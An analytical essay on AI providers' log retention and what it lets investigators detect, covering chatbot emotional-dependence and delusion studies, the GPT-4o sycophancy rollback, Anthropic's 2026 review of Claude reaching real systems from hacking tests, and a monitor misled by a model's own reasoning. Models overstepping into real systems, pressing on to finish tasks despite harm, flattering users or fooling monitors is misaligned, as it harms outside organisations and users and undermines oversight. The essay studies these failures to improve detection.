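*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to label more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, dependence or pet names. It focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone among the 1,000 heaviest users of this feature on a given day joined the study and stayed in it. For three months, the researchers tracked the roughly 6,000 of these people who spoke mostly English.

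Most of these heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But in the top tenth of users the classifiers fired regularly, and for a few people they fired in more than half of their conversations. For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed a given sign. The line was flat or falling for most people, but it rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something in these people's lives had caused the rise.

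The study needed labels linked to an account for three months, but it stored no text. A provider that deletes text after 30 days could do the same, as long as it labels each conversation before deleting it and keeps the labels for longer. Phang and colleagues began tracking people only once they were heavy users, so the study can't show how their use became heavy. The researchers would have needed records from before these people stood out.

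The two organisations also ran a four-week trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

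People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it than others with the same starting scores. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so both changes might reflect the season or the holidays.

The trial's records included more than 300,000 messages, and each participant's messages could be matched with their questionnaires. A log that deletes text after 30 days would have lost the first day's conversations two days after the trial ended. Phang and colleagues also think 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes in well-being to show, and in a trial longer than 30 days, such a log would delete the first conversations before the trial ended.

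### Changes over a year

Anthropic's research on Claude shows how a retention period can determine which trends a company can measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

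A week of text was enough for these rates, so a 30-day retention period would have been long enough. But privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could count a harm as having happened only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for instance by saying they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. A user who sent the message, lost a friend and never mentioned it again would not be counted.

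Sharma and colleagues needed a year of conversations to look for a trend, but Anthropic kept conversations that long only if users had rated them with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers sampled more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the share with moderate or severe potential for harm had risen, most sharply around June 2025.

The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started to leave ratings. The share can also rise when the number of worrying conversations stays the same. If 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are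 worrying and 400 are complaints about simple errors, a better model that makes no such errors would raise the worrying share from 2% to 3.3%. A random sample of ordinary conversations from each month would have removed the uncertainty about who leaves ratings, but Anthropic had deleted the conversations needed for one.

The ratings are also a poor way to detect this kind of harm. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They were also unusually positive when they had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, but less positive than usual when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A provider that waits for complaints will therefore seldom hear from users who still believe what the chatbot told them.

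### Beliefs that build up over months

The longest histories available to outside researchers come from users themselves. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The messages came from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families reported it. One user started with career advice, moved on to spirituality and romance, and eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another wrote a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with one of the characters.

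The eleven histories with dates cover 346 to 1,006 days from first message to last, with a median of 583. These spans probably include long periods of ordinary use, so they overstate how long the delusions took to develop. Even so, a log that deletes text after 30 days would hold less than a tenth of the shortest history. It might also miss the most relevant part, since in six of the eleven the longest conversation came in the first quarter of the history. The research was possible only because people still had their old chats and could export or copy them.

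The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and had a language model apply them to every message. The model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

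These percentages are rough. When human reviewers checked a random sample of messages, they agreed with only 19 of the 49 codes that the language model had assigned. Two of the 19 people also wrote or received nearly half of all the messages, so percentages counted by message largely describe those two.

Donated histories also lack some of what a provider could have recorded. The researchers could not identify the model for nine of the 19 people. When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT's export files include the alternative versions of the conversation, but the researchers had to choose one to get a single thread. If someone asked for new replies until the chatbot agreed with them, that thread would show only the agreement. The researchers also left out hidden messages, such as instructions from the system, that may have influenced the replies.

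Researchers can also use old chat histories to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It has current chatbots write the next reply to each of 677 excerpts from these conversations, then checks the replies for behaviour associated with such spirals. The chatbots still showed this behaviour. But an older model wrote the chatbot's side of each excerpt, so the test can't show whether a newer model would have let the conversation get that far.

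Testing with long histories matters because a chatbot can behave well at first and badly later. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, it may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but respond less safely after many more messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

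### Why the April 2025 update surfaced within days

OpenAI noticed the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within two days of completing the release. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The flattery was noticeable in single replies, so nobody had to follow a user over time to see it. Millions of people had also used the previous version only days before and could compare the two from memory. A few days of records are enough to detect this kind of fault.

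The tests before release missed the flattery partly because they measured what users liked at the time. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how much they used it. It had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training as a reward. If people tend to give flattering replies a thumbs up, this training encourages flattery, and the flattery then improves the test results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. In its first statement, quoted in a post on its community forum (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025)), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions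 with ChatGPT evolve over time.

Restoring the previous version solved the problem people had noticed but did not end the slower one. GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the donated chats whose model is known, but the flattering version was in use for less than a week. Even the shortest dated history covers almost a year, so that version is unlikely to explain much of what these people went through. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusions in the conversations with GPT-5, which came later.

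### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

None of this research shows how often a chatbot makes a healthy person ill. The four-week trial randomly assigned people to text or a voice, so it can show that the expressive voice led people to spend more time with ChatGPT, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. But people chose how much to use it, and those whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to it more, so the trial can't show that spending more time made them lonelier.

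There is some evidence that heavy users differed beforehand, as people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. Starting scores also predicted final scores very well. Other things being equal, someone who began one point lonelier than another participant on the four-point scale ended about 0.9 points lonelier than them. The correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and the change in socialising over the four weeks was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change between people. A small average effect could still include a large effect on a few people, but the trial had too few participants to study such rare cases.

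The donated histories have the opposite weakness, because they come only from people who were harmed. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others. Moore and colleagues also excluded histories without signs of delusion. They found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but the study has no comparison group. If chatbots flatter contented users just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people developed delusions. Romantic messages were also linked to longer conversations, perhaps because declarations of love keep people talking, or because people already attached to a chatbot talk longer and receive more such declarations.

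A provider could make a better comparison by following the same users through an update that they did not choose. It could measure how often each person's conversations show signs of dependence in the month before the update and the month after. As in the case-crossover study of rofecoxib, comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences such as a lonely temperament. Across many users, events such as divorces would not all fall just after the update. If the provider gives the new version to a random half of its users first, it can also allow for holidays and news stories. Such a study needs two months of labels linked to accounts. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, and people who agree may again differ from those who don't.

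### Linking conversations to what happened afterwards

Even that comparison would measure only what people write to a chatbot. Someone who stops mentioning loneliness may have made friends or given up talking about it. One of the 19 people whose histories Moore and colleagues analysed died by suicide, but for most of the 19 the researchers had no diagnosis or other health record.

The simplest remedy is to ask people. Phang and colleagues showed ChatGPT users a short survey and linked the answers to their accounts. They received 4,076 responses but could compare answers with conversations for only about 400 people, because they needed respondents who had spoken mostly English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations. But a survey can't reach people who have stopped using the chatbot, who may include those it harmed most.

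Linking accounts to medical records would avoid this but is much harder. A provider may have only an email address, while a hospital has a name, a date of birth and a patient number. An organisation that both sides trust would have to match the two sets of records, with the users' consent or another legal basis, and give researchers the combined records with each person identified only by a code. The researchers would also need dates from both sides, and comparable people who used the chatbot without falling ill.

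Researchers need many participants if they start with the users. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 light users enter hospital with a first episode of psychosis in a year, and that heavy use doubles the risk. A cohort study would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one user in twenty agreed to take part, the provider would have to invite more than three million people.

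Starting with the patients would take far fewer people. If a tenth of people without psychosis are heavy users and heavy use doubles the odds of psychosis, about 280 patients and 280 controls would be enough. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, took a small step in this direction when they searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But such notes mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or the psychiatrist asked. A hospital could instead ask every new patient with psychosis, and a set of similar people without it, to share their chat histories.

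To tell whether the heavy use or the illness came first, researchers need dated conversations from before the first symptoms, well before the diagnosis. Psychosis often develops gradually over months, and someone in its early stages may start talking to a chatbot at night because they can't sleep or no longer trust their friends. Eight of the 19 donated histories had no dates, so researchers could not have used them for this even if a doctor had recorded exactly when each person fell ill.

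## Searching old logs after an alarm

Once somebody suspects a pattern, investigators can search old logs for it. In a full review, they stop the deletion of records, write down what counts as a case, search all the records with software, and have people check samples of the results. They then divide the number of cases by the number of comparable uses to get a rate, compare it with the rate from an earlier period, test what caused the behaviour, and tell the people it affected. Anthropic carried out a large review like this in 2026 and corrected its first results six weeks after publishing them.

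### From the alarm to the first results

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. Anthropic runs similar tests, in which a model must find a piece of secret text on a simulated network. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off.

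Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built these tests.

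| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An incident occurs that the July search will miss |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents found in July occurs |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its disclosure |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
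| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a longer investigation |

Anthropic sent the notifications six days after the alarm. It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

An alarm can also come from inside a company and not be acted on. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) cites OpenAI's own report on its incident. According to that report, an internal team saw the models communicating without permission in late May. Nobody passed on how important this was, and the incident was disclosed about two months later. Staff who notice something odd therefore need to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to start a review.

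### Saving the records and defining a case

After an alarm, the provider should first pause deletion, because the later steps take time. If it deletes text after 30 days, it loses another day of its oldest records for each day it spends discussing what to search for. The pause should cover the suspicious conversations, the records from before the suspected change, and the counts of ordinary use. The provider should also keep the model from being deleted.

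Some of the evidence may belong to another organization. Anthropic's tests ran in an environment Irregular had built, where a log of network traffic could have shown connections to the internet regardless of what the model wrote about them. Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. He had already asked about early warnings of this kind in August, and considered Anthropic's reply insufficient.

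Next, the investigators write a case definition. For the agent that cancels appointments, it might be "the agent cancelled an appointment that the user had not named, without asking first". Two people can try the definition on the same 50 records and rewrite it if they often disagree. They should settle the definition before the main search, because an embarrassingly high count could tempt them to narrow it.

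A narrow definition can also leave out related behaviour. Anthropic's July review looked for unauthorised access to real systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four milder kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. The company judged that the cases found so far had minimal effects. A reader who knew only the July results might have thought there were only six runs to report.

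The definition should also state which records the search covers. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs came from. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model or month is missing from the results because nothing happened or because nobody searched those records.

### Searching everything and estimating the misses

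In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts. The search was fast but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company discovered them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These runs included the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The corrected total was seven runs in four incidents.

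Anthropic explained in September that it then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how many others the search could have missed. A search that catches only 47% of cases would have a 5% chance of catching all four. These four were also an easy test, because the people who designed the search already knew about them.

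Human reviewers usually estimate how many cases a search missed by reading a random sample of the records it rejected. This works for common behaviour but is unreliable when the behaviour is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million rejected transcripts and found nothing, then by the rule of three the search could still have missed about 472,000 cases.

Two other ways to estimate how many cases a search misses need much less reading. Investigators can hide known examples among the records and count how many the search flags. If it flags 85 of 100, it probably catches about 85% of real cases that resemble them. They can also run two searches that work in different ways. Suppose the first finds 40 cases and the second finds 30, of which 24 were also found by the first. The second search found 24 of the first's 40, so it seems to catch 60% of cases, which suggests a total of 50.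 Together the searches have found 46, so about four are missing. The true number is higher if both searches tend to overlook the same cases, which may well happen when similar language models run them.

A model's own reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, a version of Claude that reads transcripts after the fact, would have caught the incidents. The monitor would probably have missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of that model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

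Removing the reasoning does not always improve detection. In another incident, an internal research model eventually realised that it had reached real systems and wrote about the harm. The monitor flagged that transcript when the reasoning was included but not when it was removed. A careful review would therefore search the records with and without the reasoning and combine the results.

People also need to check a sample of the flagged records to see how many are false alarms, although these reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged training tasks that rewarded cheating or could not be solved. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Having two people judge each record separately would catch some of these errors.

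### Counting the cases and comparing periods

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is of limited use because the denominator counts all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it may have had little reason to use it in most of them. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the connection was open and the model had trouble reaching its intended target. Four of the six runs also used the same test scenario, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

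Comparing periods is even harder with so few cases. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that a target was real. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The warning was justified. Anthropic later ran several models through a simulated test resembling the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7, 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour.

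A provider can more easily investigate a behaviour that is common in ordinary conversations. It can take equal random samples from before and after an update, remove the dates and version names, and have the same people or program label both samples.

### Testing the cause on the old model

Doctors who suspect a drug of causing a rash can stop the drug and see whether the rash clears up (dechallenge). If it does, they can give the drug again and see whether the rash returns (rechallenge). A rash that clears up and returns with the drug is strong evidence that the drug caused it, though some rashes come and go anyway. Doctors rarely restart a drug on purpose if the reaction was dangerous, and neither test helps with permanent harm, such as the cancers that diethylstilbestrol caused.

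Doctors can test whether a drug caused a side effect by stopping it and then restarting it. Investigators can do something similar with a model version by withdrawing it to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer, and by running the stored prompts through it again. They can rerun these prompts thousands of times without harming anyone, as long as the model's actions reach only simulated tools. Unlike a doctor with a patient, they can also change one detail of a prompt and keep everything else the same.

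Anthropic used the transcripts of its incidents to restart a model partway through a run, edit what the model had just seen, and measure how often it went on to do the same thing. Claude Mythos 5 had taken nearly 1,900 actions in its run, so the researchers could choose restart points just before its most important decisions.

Mythos 5 was rerun from one such moment with added evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that they might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, it never continued by the same route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

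The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that it must deal only with the systems named in its task. It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. It never stopped without a reminder. Instructions evidently became much less effective after the model had worked for a few more turns.

These experiments changed Anthropic's account of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task and had been willing to risk harm to finish it. It also regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

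The reruns also cast doubt on the best news from July, that the internal research model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it mostly carried on. A log records only one of the many ways a model might have acted, and in this case the recorded behaviour seems to have been unusually good.

In its reruns, Anthropic used Claude to simulate the tools' responses, which can't perfectly match what the real systems would have returned. The restarted model also sees everything it did earlier in the transcript, so it may continue misbehaving partly because it has already begun. To learn how the misbehaviour started, a provider has to rerun the task from the beginning.

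None of this is possible if the provider has deleted the model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on. It does not clearly cover early versions that a company tests and then replaces, such as the version of Opus 4.6 in the January incident. For models like that, a deletion hold needs to include the weights and should also include the software around the model.

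### Telling the people affected

Notice to affected organisations should not wait for the other steps, even though it comes last in the list. These organisations have to repair their systems, and they may be about to delete their own logs. Anthropic notified those affected three days after identifying the incidents and more than six weeks before it published its analysis of the causes.

Notifying an affected organisation can also help the investigators, because it may know about damage that doesn't appear in the AI company's transcripts, just as a patient knows whether a mole turned out to be melanoma. For the milder cases it reported in October, some of which involved websites of US government agencies, Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. To warn individual users, a chatbot provider must be able to link conversations to accounts. It must also word the message carefully,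 because someone else may read an email about a conversation on suicide or an illness.

### Records that nobody had read

The April transcripts were about three months old when someone first searched them for the incident, and the January transcript was about seven months old. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it would still have found the three incidents in July, but it probably would have missed the fourth, which it discovered a few weeks later.

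Because the logs had been retained, Anthropic found three incidents in a day once it decided to search them. The three-month delay came from not searching earlier. The same search at the end of April could have found the first incident within weeks, and perhaps prevented the later ones.

Anthropic admits that its monitoring had largely overlooked tests of this kind, especially those run in other companies' environments. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reviewing a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have given it about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Reviewing 10% would have raised the chance to 47%, and the automated review could still have missed the problem.

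Even if the existing monitor had been run on every transcript, it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic has since built a classifier that flags attempts to leave a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

### The biological-weapons filters that did not run

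Anthropic's second case involves a missing safeguard rather than a misbehaving model. In May 2025, the company first released models with filters meant to block anyone from using Claude to help make biological weapons. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers for training.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed an eleven-month gap in the bioweapon filtering of contractor chats. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers, so the monitoring system received no sign of the problem. Anthropic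 could check the period only because the raw transcripts still existed.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the people had written in those months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
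| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The finding is well supported for the 62 transcripts from everyone else, because people read them all. It is weaker for the 378 red-teaming transcripts, because people read only 30 of them. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of including none. The red-teaming transcripts also deserved more attention than most, since someone who wanted help with a weapon could hide best among people whose job was to ask for it. The risk report says that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of the contractors' employers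 before April 2026, and mentions red-teaming as the likely role. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have taken one person perhaps a week or two.

The larger uncertainty is about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. The Next Web describes no check of these. A random sample would have helped little, because reviewers would have to read about 4 million exchanges without finding a case to be confident that the 133 million contained fewer than 100. Anthropic could have run a better test using the red-teaming, by reading a sample of conversations from contractors assigned to ask about biological weapons and counting how many of the truly harmful ones Sonnet 5 had flagged.

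The search also covered only what people wrote, so it could have missed dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. It could also have missed a project spread over many short conversations, none of which looked alarming alone. The average person on these platforms produced more than 2,600 exchanges, so the fact that conversations were short is not very reassuring unless somebody also looked at each person's conversations together.

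Anthropic's review is therefore good evidence against frequent, obvious misuse by contractors, but much weaker evidence that no skilled person misused the models even once. Rare, skilled misuse matters more for biological weapons, because a single success could be catastrophic. Anthropic also concluded from the discovery that other gaps of this kind, still unknown to it, were more likely than it had thought. It revised the overall risk rating in its February report from "very low" to "low", because that report had not considered these platforms.

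### METR's judgement of the evidence

The August report also covers the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because the incidents in the hacking tests had made it less certain.

One of those arguments is that Anthropic's monitoring of transcripts would reveal a badly misbehaving model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not notice its models breaking into real systems until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. This is a fair objection to the monitoring of tests. It is weaker for Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, which the company monitored more extensively, although that monitoring included the program that Mythos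 5's reasoning would have misled.

METR, which had better information, reached a similar view. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because they think the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. From examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they had the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

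METR and Anthropic agree on the rating but not on how much the monitoring contributes to it. This disagreement will matter more as models improve, because their limited ability will offer less protection. Anthropic has meanwhile extended its monitoring to nearly all of its internal use of AI agents, which METR's judgement of the situation in July does not reflect.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. For METR's separate investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic has agreed to much wider access, including transcripts from outside the incident period and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. METR can search those transcripts itself instead of judging Anthropic's account of its findings.

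## Keeping less: samples, summaries and labels

Anthropic was able to find a seven-month-old incident because it had kept the transcripts of its tests. A chatbot provider that kept every conversation for that long would also be storing details of its users' illnesses, debts and family quarrels, almost none of which an investigator would ever need. The provider can keep less by storing only a sample of conversations, storing labels or group summaries instead of the text, or deleting records in stages.

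### Keeping a sample

The simplest rule is to give every conversation the same small chance of being kept, such as 1 in 100, and delete the rest. Because the sample contains full text, investigators can search it for any behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of at the time. But it will contain few examples of anything rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. Requests that broke the company's rules on elections made up about 0.002%, which is at most about five conversations. With a count of five, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the observed rate to more than twice it, so the rate could double the next month without anyone being able to tell.

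A stratified sample divides the conversations into groups and keeps a different share of each. The groups could be model versions, which investigators will want to compare, or types of use, since medical questions carry more risk than requests for recipes. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, 100,000 of them about symptoms. The provider could keep 1 in 200 of those and 1 in 2,000 of the rest, or 500 and 4,950 a day. Symptoms would then account for 9% of the sample but only 1% of actual use. To estimate how often something happens across the whole service, an analyst has to count each symptom conversation as 200 and each of the others as 2,000, so the provider must store the sampling rate with every record. It should also keep some conversations from every group, because the program that sorts them may put a medical question in the wrong one.

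Neither of these samples is useful for following one person. If a provider keeps 1% of conversations, it has a one in ten billion chance of keeping all five in which the man in the earlier example withdrew from his friends. If it instead keeps every conversation from 1% of users, the chance is one in a hundred. The software can choose these users by calculating a fingerprint of each account code and keeping the accounts whose fingerprint ends in, say, 00. Users in the sample then stay in it, and new users with matching fingerprints join automatically.

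With this method, a few people lose more privacy than everyone else, and a person is much easier to recognise from a whole history than from a single conversation. Asking for volunteers would be fairer, but volunteers may use the chatbot differently from everyone else.

### Keeping suspected cases and a comparison group

Epidemiologists can study rare outcomes more efficiently with a case-cohort design. They choose a random comparison group from the whole cohort at the start, then add everyone who later develops the disease. If they have frozen a blood sample from each of 50,000 people, they may need to test only a few thousand. The Kaiser researchers chose their controls to match people who had already had heart attacks, but a case-cohort comparison group doesn't depend on any particular disease, so researchers can use it to study several.

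That makes the design suitable as a storage rule, because a provider has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will investigate. The provider keeps every conversation that a classifier flags or a user complains about, plus a random sample of all conversations. In a service with 100 million conversations a month, the agent that deletes a wanted file once in a million conversations would do so about 100 times. The classifier described earlier flags 90 of these cases and about 10,000 harmless conversations. With a random 1 in 1,000 conversations as the comparison group, the provider stores about 110,000 conversations, or 0.11% of the total. A uniform sample of the same size would have about a one in ten chance of containing any real cases.

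Months later, someone wants to know whether the agent deletes files more often when it has permission to act without asking. Reviewers find that it had this permission in 60 of the 90 real cases but in 20% of the comparison group. So there were 60 cases in about 20 million conversations with the permission and 30 in about 80 million without it, which makes the rate eight times as high with the permission.

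This works only if somebody suspected the cases at the time. If no classifier checked for deleted files and no user complained, the provider has only the comparison group, which will probably contain no cases.

Real retention rules can also preserve the suspected cases without a proper comparison group. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down. It also keeps chats from people who allow training on them. Both groups are self-selected, the same problem Sharma and colleagues had with rated conversations.

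### Keeping labels after deleting the text

A derived label takes a few bytes and usually reveals much less about a person than the conversation does, so a provider can justify keeping it longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets separate retention periods for the consumer versions of Claude.

| Record | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| Chats that the user deletes | 30 days after deletion |
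| Chats from users who allow training | 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Chats that users rate or attach to a bug report | 5 years |
| Text of chats flagged as breaking the usage policy | 2 years |
| Safety scores of those flagged chats | 7 years |

The company may keep chats for longer if the law requires it, to settle a dispute, or to deal with violations of its policy.

Anthropic may have the safety score of a flagged chat without its text for up to five years. It could use the scores to count flags from month to month, but it could no longer check whether a flag was right, and many are wrong. When Tamkin, McCain and colleagues examined Anthropic's classifiers in 2024, they found that the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how much damage a monster does. The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit material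 when the user had asked for a translation. A company needs the text to relabel old chats after fixing such errors. If it has only the scores, a drop in flags could reflect either less misuse or fewer harmless chats of the kind that the classifiers wrongly flag.

A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy provided for keeping safety scores from all products for seven years, whereas the current page mentions only flagged chats. Keeping fewer scores is better for privacy, but it removes the total needed to calculate the share of chats flagged, along with any evidence of score changes below the threshold. For example, if a classifier flags everything above 0.8 and a new model version moves thousands of chats from 0.3 to 0.7, the scores of flagged chats would not change.

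The main weakness of labels is that they can't identify a behaviour nobody has named yet. The sycophancy scores in the invented case had this problem, and OpenAI could not have used safety scores to count mentions of goblins.

Labels that record simple facts probably stay useful longer than labels that record judgements. If the company in the invented case had noted whether each reply about symptoms mentioned a doctor, it could have checked in August whether such mentions became less common when the January version came out. This would be only an indirect clue, since a chatbot can mention a doctor to say there is no need to see one.

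### Keeping summaries of groups

Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights, reduces a large batch of conversations to a list of groups with descriptions. In the process that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe, a language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. Another model turns one of the answers into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and an algorithm uses these to sort the conversations into groups. A language model then writes a title and short description for each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information.

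Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. They tested privacy by following the summaries of 5,000 real conversations through each step, and found no private information in the final groups. Clio is also cheap, at about $49 for a run on 100,000 conversations. At that rate, covering a service with ten million conversations a day would cost roughly $1.8 million a year.

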